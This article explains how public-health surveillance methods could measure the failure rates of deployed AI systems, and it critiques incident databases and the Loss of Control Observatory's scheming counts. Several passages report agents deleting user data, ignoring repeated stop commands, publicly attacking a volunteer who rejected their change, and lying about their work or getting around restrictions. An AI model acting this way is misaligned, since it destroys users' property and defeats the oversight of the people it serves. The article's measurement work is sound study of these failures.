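# Epidemiological surveillance methods for tracking failure rates of deployed AI systems

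## Why a count of AI failures is not a failure rate

Epidemiological surveillance of AI systems uses public health methods to estimate how often AI systems fail in use, and whether that rate is rising or falling. A failure is any output or action that meets a stated definition of error, harm or misbehaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user or a coding agent deleting files its user wanted to keep. No public record covers all such failures. Newspapers report the dramatic ones, users complain about some of the others, and companies log many that they do not publish. Health agencies have worked from incomplete records for more than a century, and since late 2025 several groups of researchers have proposed applying what those agencies learned to AI.

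### Surveillance in public health

*Public Health Surveillance in the United States*, by Thacker, Qualters and Lee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes surveillance as work in which an agency collects health data continuously, analyses them, and passes the results to people who can act on them. By this definition, a one-off study of how many people have a disease is not surveillance, and neither is an archive that nobody analyses.

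CDC's *Public Health Surveillance*, a training text, describes several ways for a health department to learn of cases. In passive surveillance, the department waits for doctors and laboratories to send reports under a set of rules. In active surveillance, its staff contact doctors and ask for cases. This costs more, so departments usually do it for a few diseases and a short time. In sentinel surveillance, a chosen sample of clinics agrees to report every case of a condition. The sample may not represent the whole country, but the same committed clinics probably report consistently from year to year. Most public information about AI failures is collected passively. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident databases, which collect accounts of AI harm, hold only what somebody published or volunteered.

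Passive reporting can miss most cases. In 2002, CDC received reports of 834,555 chlamydia infections in the United States, roughly 30 percent of the estimated 2.8 million new infections a year. Most infected people have no symptoms and never ask for a test, whereas rabies is much harder to overlook. AI failures probably also differ in how easily they are noticed. A fatal crash brings the police and reporters, while someone who gets a fluent, wrong answer about a tax rule may never find out it was wrong.

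### The three factors behind a count

Suppose that people use an AI system in N sessions over a year, that a failure occurs in a share r of those sessions, and that each failure has a probability p of entering the record an analyst later reads. Then:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability = N × r × p

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. It can be measured in units such as sessions, miles driven or agent tasks. The table shows a hypothetical system over two years.

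| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | × 5 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
| Failures that occur | 100 | 250 | × 2.5 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 6% | × 3 |
| Expected reports | 2 | 15 | × 7.5 |
| Reports per million sessions | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |

Reports rise 7.5-fold while the system becomes half as likely to fail in any given session, so a chart of reports alone would suggest that the product is rapidly getting worse. The actual number of failures also rises, from 100 to 250, which matters to a regulator concerned with total harm. Neither the failure rate nor the total number of failures can be determined from the 15 reports alone.

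Dividing the count by use does not solve the problem in this example, because reports per million sessions rise from 2 to 3. An analyst who knew the exact number of sessions but not the reporting probability would conclude that the failure rate had risen by 50 percent, when it had halved. If the reporting probability had stayed at 2 percent, year 2 would have produced 5 reports, or 1 per million sessions, and the analyst would have seen the halving even though 98 percent of failures went unreported. A low reporting probability therefore does little harm to the estimate of a trend if it is steady, but a changing one can make an improvement look like a decline. A low probability does leave few reports to work with, and a year with 2 expected reports will produce none about one time in seven.

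The share of failures that get reported is unlikely to stay constant. CDC lists common reasons why reported cases rise when the disease has not: publicity sends people to the doctor, a laboratory adopts a new test, or physicians become more aware of a condition or of their duty to report it. In one CDC exercise, a state that used to see one to three tuberculosis cases a year has just received 17 reports in three months, during which a newspaper ran an article about a sick three-year-old. The answer key lists six possible explanations, with a true increase in incidence last. Similarly, a lawsuit in the news, a new complaint button or a better automatic detector can each raise the share of AI failures that get reported without any change in the model.

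Health officials usually treat an apparent increase as real until someone shows otherwise, because their first duty is to protect people. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to investigate, but it would be a bad way to measure a rate.

### Who has proposed the borrowing

Two papers from 2026 make the case most directly, and both begin from these three factors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of a reliable way to tell how a particular AI risk develops over time. Its model is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had poor case counts and decided how to act by judging which phase of the epidemic they were in. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion and endemic stages to "rare and mitigated", each with its own policy responses. The analyst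 first adjusts the counts for late reports, exposure and media attention. Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried this on self-driving cars and deepfakes (fake video, images or audio made with AI) and concluded that the statistics should inform a panel of experts but could not replace one.

Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, said in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud had become a default business model. Four days later *The Guardian* ran a story on the post under a headline that called it a "study". Such coverage may well prompt more people to report deepfake fraud, which would raise the next count.

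*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier problem, the lack of an agreed method for analysing incident data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after they reach the market, and a code of practice sets a similar expectation for providers of the largest general-purpose models, but neither text specifies a method of analysis. The paper proposes a simple one, in which the analyst writes down exactly what to count and among whom, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and compares the two trends. The result is classified as escalating, mitigating, concentrating or receding, or as inconclusive if there is too little evidence to decide. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to levels because, as the invented system illustrates, a stable bias cancels when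 one period is compared with another. In their main case, on chatbots and self-harm, estimated harm grew while harm per relevant conversation fell, a pattern similar to the example above.

The two papers share three authors, Simon Mylius, Peter Slattery and Sean McGregor, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. This hardly matters for the identity, which is arithmetic, but it matters more for the judgement that public health is the right field to borrow from.

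Other writers use "epidemiology" for related projects. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues treat AI as something people are exposed to, like air pollution, and want to study its effects on their health (*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes using patterns of misalignment across a population of outputs to judge a single output, much as a doctor uses population data to treat one patient.

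### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

AI systems resemble pathogens most in the measurement problems they pose. Mengesha and colleagues write that both reach populations of unknown size, that exposure is hard to measure, and that reporting is incomplete and uneven. These problems don't depend on how a disease causes harm, so epidemiological methods can also be used for AI systems.

The analogy is weaker for spread, because influenza passes from person to person, so that this week's cases produce next week's, while one user's bad answer does not infect another user. AI failures cluster because many deployments run the same model, so they more closely resemble an outbreak from a common source, such as a contaminated batch of food. Thacker and colleagues describe such an outbreak in the spring of 1955. Soon after the United States began vaccinating against polio, doctors linked cases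 of the disease to the vaccine, and the Surgeon General halted the programme. Within days, CDC's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, had set up a national system of daily reports from every state. Investigators traced the problem to a single manufacturer within weeks, and vaccination resumed within months.

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI failures are similar across hospitals because one vendor supplies them all with the same model, alert thresholds and performance claims, not because the failures spread like an epidemic. Its example is a tool that the records company Epic built to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Other hospitals using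 the tool had inherited the same thresholds, though the error rates at each would depend on its patients and routines. Models of contagion are therefore of little use for surveillance here, but it is very useful to ask, as Langmuir's team did, whose product was involved. A possible exception is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, which can pass from user to user and cause failures that might well grow like an infection.

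A second difficulty is that AI systems change over time. Pathogens evolve too, but a provider can replace a model for everyone overnight. Parikh and colleagues observe that updates alter the "agent" between observations, and that a single update can change what millions of people are exposed to, wherever they live. Suppose one version fails once in 10,000 sessions, its successor fails once in 40,000, and the provider switches halfway through a month of even use. The month's average is one failure in 16,000 sessions, which is not the rate of either version. However, the provider knows the date of the switch, and a sharp change on a known date allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison than most epidemiologists ever get.

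Some AI failures are caused deliberately by fraudsters and hackers, who change tactics when a defence starts to work, so last year's failure rate is a poor guide to this year's. Deliberate attacks also make both the numerator and the denominator of the rate unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their framework assumes risk builds up through recorded use, whereas attackers "declare nothing" and failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Reports of such attacks might fall because defences improved or because attacks were better concealed, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

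Failures could be easier to count for AI than for disease. No health ministry has a record of every infection, but a chatbot's provider may have stored every conversation. If so, the provider has the data for both the numerator and the denominator, and can look for unreported failures in its logs. But the provider has an interest in the result, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that when records stay inside the developer, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the company to account.

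Even a complete log can miss failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations monitor and report AI incidents, cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. Logs also miss harms that happen after the conversation ends.

### What the methods require

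To work back from a count to a rate, an analyst needs five things. Few public sources on AI supply them all.

1. A stable case definition: written criteria that decide which events count. When health agencies widened the definition of AIDS in 1993, reported cases jumped with no matching jump in the disease. For AI the criteria must also settle whether one model's fault, repeated across a thousand deployments, is one case or a thousand, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.
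2. A denominator that matches the reports in period and in kind. Hospitals divide surgical wound infections by the number of operations, since people who had no operation could not have had the infection. Failures of a coding agent likewise need coding tasks underneath them, and a company's total user numbers are a poor substitute.
3. A reporting probability that the analyst knows or can estimate. For a trend, good evidence that it has not changed will do.
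4. Dates of occurrence as well as dates of report. An office that holds back its December cases and files them all in the second week of January creates an outbreak on paper.
5. Labels for the model version and the deployment. Langmuir's team could trace the polio cases because each one led back to a manufacturer. A report that says only "an AI chatbot" leads back to nobody, and an analyst cannot match it to the right denominator either.

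## What counts as one AI failure, and what public databases record

A health agency writes its case definition so that a doctor or clerk can decide whether a patient counts as a case. The criteria cover symptoms and test results, and usually also restrict cases to certain people, places, and dates. Databases of AI failures define a failure in different ways, and their definitions often don't specify where one failure ends and the next begins.

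### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Case definitions often have grades, because investigators have few laboratory results in the first days of an outbreak. One CDC teaching example defines cases for an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that causes severe food poisoning, among the schoolchildren of one county. In simplified form, a confirmed case was a child whose stool sample grew the bacterium, a probable case was a child with bloody diarrhoea and no laboratory result, and a possible case (called "suspected" in many other definitions) was a child with cramps and ordinary diarrhoea. In every grade, the child had to have fallen ill within the same few days.

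Investigators tend to start with the loose grades so they miss few patients. They switch to the strict grades when looking for the cause, because including children with unrelated stomach upsets would obscure differences between the sick and the well. A county with 20 confirmed, 30 probable and 150 possible cases has a total of 20, 50 or 200, depending on which grades the health department includes. If the department publishes only confirmed cases one month and all three grades the next, its chart will show a tenfold rise even if the same number of children fell ill in both months.

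An equivalent case definition for AI could treat a failure as confirmed when a provider's log or a complete transcript shows it and someone has checked what the user asked for. A believable screenshot would make a probable case, and an unsupported account a suspected one. Neither of the two best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), sorts its records this way. AIID's editors do signal doubt in their wording. Most titles in the batch of new records listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), on the database's blog, contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". By an epidemiologist's standard, these are mostly suspected cases, so adding them up gives a count of credible allegations.

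### Harm, near harm and hazard

AIID counts an event as an incident if an AI system was involved and somebody alleges that the event harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is a hazard.

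The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD classify near misses differently. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. AIID lists this as incident 1539, in the same series as fatal crashes. Under the OECD's wording, it would be a hazard rather than an incident, assuming nobody was hurt. An analyst who compared "incidents" in the two databases would be comparing harms plus near misses with harms alone.

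"Hazard" is also a much broader category than "near harm". A near miss is a specific event, whereas a hazard can be almost any plausible future harm. The OECD's AIM list of incidents and hazards includes a speech-like item in which China's minister of state security warns of threats from AI, and a record about a company's study of AI agents that developed a private shorthand in simulated environments. Both may deserve a policymaker's attention, but neither describes a failure of a deployed system.

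Because the definition includes harm that AI causes "indirectly," it can cover cases in which the AI worked as intended. AIM's software classed job cuts at the bank Barclays as an incident because, according to the OECD page, greater use of AI had made some work more efficient and led to a 5 percent smaller workforce. Losing a job is a harm, so the classification fits the definition, but the AI presumably did what Barclays wanted. The record therefore belongs in a study of AI's effects on workers but not in a count of AI malfunctions.

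These definitions suit a library, which is roughly what both databases are: it is better for a library to hold a doubtful item than to lose it. A rate needs something narrower. (Laws that require companies to report "serious incidents" use narrower definitions again.)

### Writing a definition for one question

Mengesha and colleagues, whose framework compares trends in harm and exposure, ask the analyst to fill in a template before opening any database. They call it SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The subject is the group under study, and the opportunity is the situation in which the event could happen to it. The risk event is the thing to count, and the timeframe sets the dates. A version for coding agents, meaning AI systems that write and run software on a user's machine, might read:

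- **Subject:** professional software developers in the United Kingdom who use coding agents.
- **Opportunity:** a session in which the agent has permission to delete or overwrite files.
- **Risk event:** the agent deletes data that the user had not asked it to delete, and the user cannot restore the data within a day.
- **Timeframe:** 1 July to 30 September 2026, by the date of the deletion.

The real deletions that Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs describe in the study discussed below are a good test of the template. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity was told to clear a cache and erased a user's whole D: drive, including years of photographs. This is clearly a case if the dates and country match. In another, a script for deleting bookmarks removed about ten times as many as intended. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the script and the user ran it, the template doesn't make clear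 whether the agent deleted anything. The analyst has to add a rule for this before counting, because a rule added afterwards could be chosen to give a preferred answer. A third agent deleted a folder through symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere. If the user had a backup from that morning, the one-day condition excludes the event, although the agent behaved just as badly.

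That last exclusion makes the count depend partly on how well developers keep backups, so the count could fall without any improvement in the agents. Dropping the exclusion would make the count track the agents' behaviour more closely, but it would also mix trivial losses with ruinous ones. The opportunity line matters as much as the risk event because it defines the denominator, which should not include sessions in which the agent could only read files.

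### One record, many failures

Even a clear definition of a failure does not determine how many failures go into one record. AIID has a single record, incident 1585, for the chat service Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. It has separate records for two delivery robots, made by different companies, that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. It also has separate records for two sets of apparently AI-generated airport videos from Kosovo, one showing voters who supported the politician Albin Kurti and the other showing voters who opposed him. These decisions are reasonable for an archive of stories, but counting each record as one failure would give two failures for the robots and one for Discord.

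The number of harms can be far larger than the number of records. One search of AIID for 2025 matched 12 records, with an assessed total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that total, and nearly all of the uncertainty in it, came from a few composite narratives, which combine many separate events, or an estimate of many, into one story. Adding 12 ordinary records would have doubled the number of incidents but barely changed the number of harms.

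Some of the composite records in AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, count a statistic as a single event. In July 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects reports of misbehaving AI, recorded about 306 incidents, and newspapers covered the total. AIM's software filed that coverage as one AI incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, on the grounds that the scale and nature of the events met the definition. In March it had done the same with coverage of the Observatory's study of nearly 700 cases, which became *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. Another record, *Global Surge in Cyber Attacks Linked to GenAI Data Exposure and Ransomware* (2026), covers a worldwide trend and describes no particular attack.

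Adding databases together can also count the same event twice, because a composite record in one may include an event that another lists separately. In February 2026, an AI agent went through the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, and ignored repeated commands to stop. The agent was built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets an AI model operate a person's accounts. AIID lists this event as incident 1542. The Observatory's researchers found 112 posts about it and merged them into one incident. AIM's March record mentions deleted emails among its nearly 700 cases, so it probably includes this event too.

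The Agent Incident Registry, a public database for failures of AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many machines the malware reached. This is defensible, since one campaign has one source and probably one remedy. Epidemiologists handle the same difficulty by counting both outbreaks and cases. If a restaurant poisons 80 diners, they record one outbreak and 80 cases. An agency that wants to know how often kitchens fail uses the outbreak count, while one planning hospital beds uses the case count. AI databases could also record both, with one field for the common cause and another for the number of separate failures or people affected, given as a range when the exact number is unknown. Analysts would still have to decide which count to use, but they would not have to reconstruct the number of failures or people affected from news stories.

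### How an event becomes a record

AIID's incidents come mostly from news reports that people submit and editors select, group and write up. Atherton reports that the database added 148 incident IDs (1471 to 1618) between May and July 2026, and warns against treating clusters among them as measures of how often harm occurred. Some of these incidents came from a review of older coverage. Only about a third of the first 122 listed date from those three months. One dates from 2021, and another concerns an earthquake warning that failed in February 2023.

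The Kosovo cluster shows how much one editor's research can change a category's count. Atherton noticed stories about AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backwards through earlier coverage that had received little attention abroad. The roundup lists 25 of the new IDs under political and civic influence operations, and 14 of those are about Kosovo. Without that research, the category would have been less than half the size. The extra records are useful to anyone studying what happens in small countries, but they provide very little evidence about whether political deepfakes became more common. Atherton raised the reporting probability in the earlier identity for one country and one type of event, possibly from near zero.

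AIM leaves selection to software. The monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD, the steps since November 2024 have been these:

1. The software retrieves events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
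3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes whichever label most of its articles received.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three articles in prominent outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the database, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

Step 5 is meant to catch duplicates, but AIM collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as separate events. A lawsuit, a verdict and an appeal over one chatbot conversation could therefore become three records, and a story that stays in the news longer has more chances to be counted again. The same OECD page gives the daily yield as around 10 incidents and hazards in one sentence and 30 in another, which would be about 3,700 or about 11,000 records a year.

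Before November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning methods, and the OECD is still relabelling the earlier records with the new methods. Until it finishes, any trend that spans that date mixes two case definitions, and a sudden rise or fall there could come entirely from the change of classifier. Because the date is public, analysts can avoid this by starting their series from that date.

AIM has about ten times as many records as the AI Incident Database. AIM listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in the autumn of 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page has shown an incident numbered 1697, so that collection holds roughly 1,700 incidents. AIM is larger at least partly because it includes hazards, runs every day without waiting for an editor, and probably splits some long stories into several records.

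### The Loss of Control Observatory

Newspapers rarely report that a coding agent ignored an instruction, so in *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected accounts from people who saw it happen. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the prototype of their Observatory. To find cases, they searched X for posts with screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They looked for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or users intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which has to meet only one half of that definition, so an agent that openly disobeys qualifies.

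Their searches combined the name of an AI product with a word for bad behaviour or a shocked reaction. A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep anything borderline, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each remaining post, including any images, from 0 to 9. Posts that scored at least 5 were then checked for duplicates. The counts for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 were as follows:

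| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Unique incidents | 698 |

About one post in 3,800 reached the third stage. Because so many posts were rejected, false alarms would make up a large share of the 895 even if the false-alarm rate were tiny. Company logs have the same problem.

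#### What a score of 5 means

The scoring rubric is the study's case definition. Most incidents score 5, which requires clear evidence, in a transcript or screenshot, of behaviour for which a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than an ordinary mistake. But a post also stays at 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is a little doubtful.

| Minimum score | Unique incidents |
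|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Raising the threshold by one point removes 74 percent of the incidents. Only one incident received an 8. In that case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, which is widely used plotting software, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected the change.

The rubric also combines how sure the reader is with how serious the behaviour was, which a case definition should keep separate. A perfectly documented small lapse and a poorly documented large one can both score 5. The researchers did have the model score harm on a separate scale, and they report that most of the harms were limited or easy to reverse. They concede that incompetence may explain the agent's behaviour better than scheming does in the worst cases, which include deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service.

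The study defines loss of control as an AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Observatory now applies the term more broadly, to any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one such case, an OpenClaw agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its own user could have the place. The agent pursued a goal in a way its user had not intended, but readers of a headline about lost control will probably imagine something more serious.

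#### How well the scorers agreed

To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts with the same rubric, and nine language models then rated them three times each. The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the amount that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ] / [Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ]

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each rater assigned their usual mix of scores at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two humans reached 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the humans' consensus, the best result of the nine.

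This is respectable, but it does not show that the model scores better than a person. The humans had to match each other's individual judgements, whereas the model usually had to match their average, which removes some of each rater's quirks. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate how well that model performs.

Squaring the gaps between scores causes a more serious problem. A one-point gap adds 1 to the disagreement and a five-point gap adds 25, so raters who often differ by one point can still have a high kappa. But at the threshold, one point decides whether something counts as an incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter scorer could have reported a few hundred fewer and still agreed very well with Claude by this measure. The 52 posts also can't be used to estimate how many of the 895 were genuine,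 because the researchers chose them to include every type of behaviour rather than drawing them at random from the accepted posts.

#### Removing duplicates

Posts about the same event can use very different words, so the researchers looked for duplicates in three passes. Software first grouped posts with similarly worded summaries, which reduced 895 posts to 809 clusters. It then merged clusters that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if their dates fell within 60 days and their texts were at least slightly alike. This reduced the number to 690. A final review of every group with three or more posts raised it to 698, mainly by separating events that the software had wrongly linked. The researchers call this review manual, but their software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

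The review sometimes separated posts about the same event. Software had grouped five posts about Replit, a coding service, and the review split them into five incidents. By the researchers' own descriptions, the first post reports a deleted production database and the third is a later report of the same deletion. The fourth reports a wiped codebase and the fifth follows up on it, while the second is a round-up of destructive behaviour by several companies' agents. The five posts therefore cover two events and a round-up, which leaves three surplus incidents. Three out of 698 hardly matter, but nobody reviewed the groups of two or gave a second check to posts that the software never grouped. Separate events can also be merged by mistake, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge, since two users can suffer very similar deletions in the same month.

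People also post about old events. The 11 posts about Claude erasing one user's home directory span 90 days. If the software fails to link a late post to the first one, it counts the event twice, the second time in the wrong month.

### Did the failures increase fivefold?

The study's most quoted result is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Daily counts in the two periods differ far more than chance would allow. Because more talk about AI could produce more reports, the researchers compared the rise with two measures of talk. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Among posts that passed the screening, the share that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. An increase in complaints about AI on X therefore does not fully explain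 the rise in incidents.

That comparison accounts for changes in people's readiness to report failures, but not for growth in the use of agents. Even if talk on X tracked readiness to report perfectly, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 would leave about a 2.9-fold rise, which is the growth in agent use multiplied by the growth in the failure rate. If use roughly tripled, the failure rate did not change, and if use grew fivefold, the rate fell by more than 40 percent. Posts about AI come from everybody who uses a chatbot or has an opinion about one, so they could easily grow by a factor of 1.7 while a much smaller group of developers gave agents several times as much work.

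This group probably did. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each released new models for agentic work. According to Eastern Eye, most of the Observatory's 2026 reports come from software developers. An agent with access to files and email can also fail in ways that a chatbot cannot, so the move from chat to agents creates new ways for a countable incident to occur even if the number of users stays the same.

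The volume of discussion is also an imperfect guide to reporting. A post without a transcript or screenshot is supposed to score 0, so the count would rise if people attached evidence more often, even if they complained no more than before. Many people may have learned from the 112 posts about Yue's inbox, in the last of the study's five months, that a disobedient agent was worth a screenshot. The OECD similarly divides AIM incidents by all AI news, and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of it. The two series cover different events and media, but the contrast between them is a reason not to read either ratio as a failure rate.

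Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that wider use of agents or changed reporting could explain the rise, and that they lack the denominator needed to measure how prone models are to scheme. Elsewhere they state more boldly that scheming-related incidents "are increasing sharply". The evidence is strong that more such incidents were reported on X, and it is quite likely that more occurred, since more agents were at work. The study offers almost no evidence on whether an hour of an agent's work became riskier. It does establish, without needing a denominator, that agents in ordinary use sometimes lie about their work and get around restrictions, behaviour that researchers had mostly documented in experiments.

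### The record of July 2026

After the Observatory published an update at the end of August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported a record of more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. The study had already found 319 in a period ending in March, so July's total can be a record only if the periods differ.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the fullest numbers in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). It reports 306 AI loss-of-control incidents in July, up from 158 in June. The highest rate was 11.3 incidents a day, from 338 incidents in the 30 days that ended on 7 August. The earlier peak was 10.5 a day, in March. Daily rates allow comparison between periods of different lengths.

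| Period | Days | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, below the March peak and level with the last period of the original study. Only the 30-day window that runs into August set a record, and by a small margin. If the March figure is also a 30-day average, it represents about 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new peak. When incidents occur independently, a count typically varies by chance by about its square root, and the difference between two counts of this size varies by about 26. Checking a rolling average every day will also find records more often than comparing fixed months.

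The June figure is harder to explain than the record. Reports ran at 10.5 a day in March, fell to half that in June and almost doubled in July. The use of agents surely did not halve in the spring, and it would be odd for agents to misbehave half as often for a month and then return to their earlier rate. Changes in what people post, how X's search returns results or how the Observatory processes posts seem likelier causes, though a faulty product release in July could have contributed. If such changes can halve and double the count within five months, they could also have produced much of the original fivefold rise. Monthly figures for how many posts the Observatory collected and screened, like those the study gave for its first and last periods, would show whether the dip began at the collection stage.

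## Failure rates per unit of use

The Loss of Control Observatory counted reports of misbehaving agents without knowing how much work those agents had done. An analyst who has both numbers can calculate a rate. Epidemiologists use several kinds of rate, but people outside the field tend to call all of them "the failure rate".

### Four measures of frequency

Suppose 1,000 software projects use the same coding agent, and each gives it 50 tasks a month. Across all the projects, the agent introduces 20 security flaws a month, and each flaw stays in the code for an average of three months before somebody repairs it.

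| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence rate | New failures per unit of exposure | 20 flaws in 50,000 tasks, or 0.4 per 1,000 tasks |
| Prevalence | Share of a population with the condition in a stated window | About 60 of the 1,000 projects have an unrepaired flaw on any given day, or 6% |
| Cumulative risk | Chance of at least one failure over a stated period | 1 − e^(−0.02 × 12), or 21% per project over a year |
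| Rate ratio | One incidence rate divided by another | 0.5, if the next version introduces 10 flaws in 50,000 tasks |

The 0.02 in the third row is again the incidence rate, but per project per month. The formula assumes that flaws occur at random across projects. If most flaws are in the projects of a few careless teams, fewer than 21 percent of projects will have one.

Prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by duration. If reviewers started repairing flaws within a month, prevalence would fall from 6 percent to 2 percent, although the agent would be writing as many flaws as before. A falling prevalence is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved. Prevalence over one period is also hard to convert to another period. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying by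 52 would not give the share of users who have such a conversation in a year, because some people have them in more than one week.

### Choosing the denominator

Two reasonable denominators can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. This happens easily with agents, because newer ones take on longer jobs. The numbers here are invented:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
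| Average length | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Agent-hours | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 20 | 50 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 5 |
| Failures per 1,000 agent-hours | 20 | 5 |

The newer agent fails 2.5 times as often per task but a quarter as often per hour. The per-task rate is more useful to a manager estimating how many tasks will need human intervention, and the per-hour rate to one who pays for supervision by the hour. Neither average compares the two versions on tasks of the same length and difficulty, which an analyst would need to do to find out whether the agent itself improved.

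*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, says the length of task that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If the tasks people assign grew at that pace and the failure rate per hour stayed the same, the failure rate per task would rise eightfold in a year. Rates per user have a similar problem, since they rise whenever each user does more with the system.

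### Small counts and the rule of three

A system may have failed only twice by chance. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. An exact 95 percent interval gives the values of m that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. If m were at the lower end of the interval, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and if m were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as low.

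| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing both ends of the confidence interval for the failure count by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. Ten failures in a million sessions are compatible with a true rate from 4.8 to 18.4 per million.

When no failures have been observed, only the upper confidence limit matters, so analysts usually put the whole 5 percent error probability on that side. They solve e^(−m) = 0.05, where m is the expected number of failures, and get m ≈ 3. After n sessions without a failure, the upper 95 percent limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 sessions without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million sessions a day would have about 3,000 failures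 a day.

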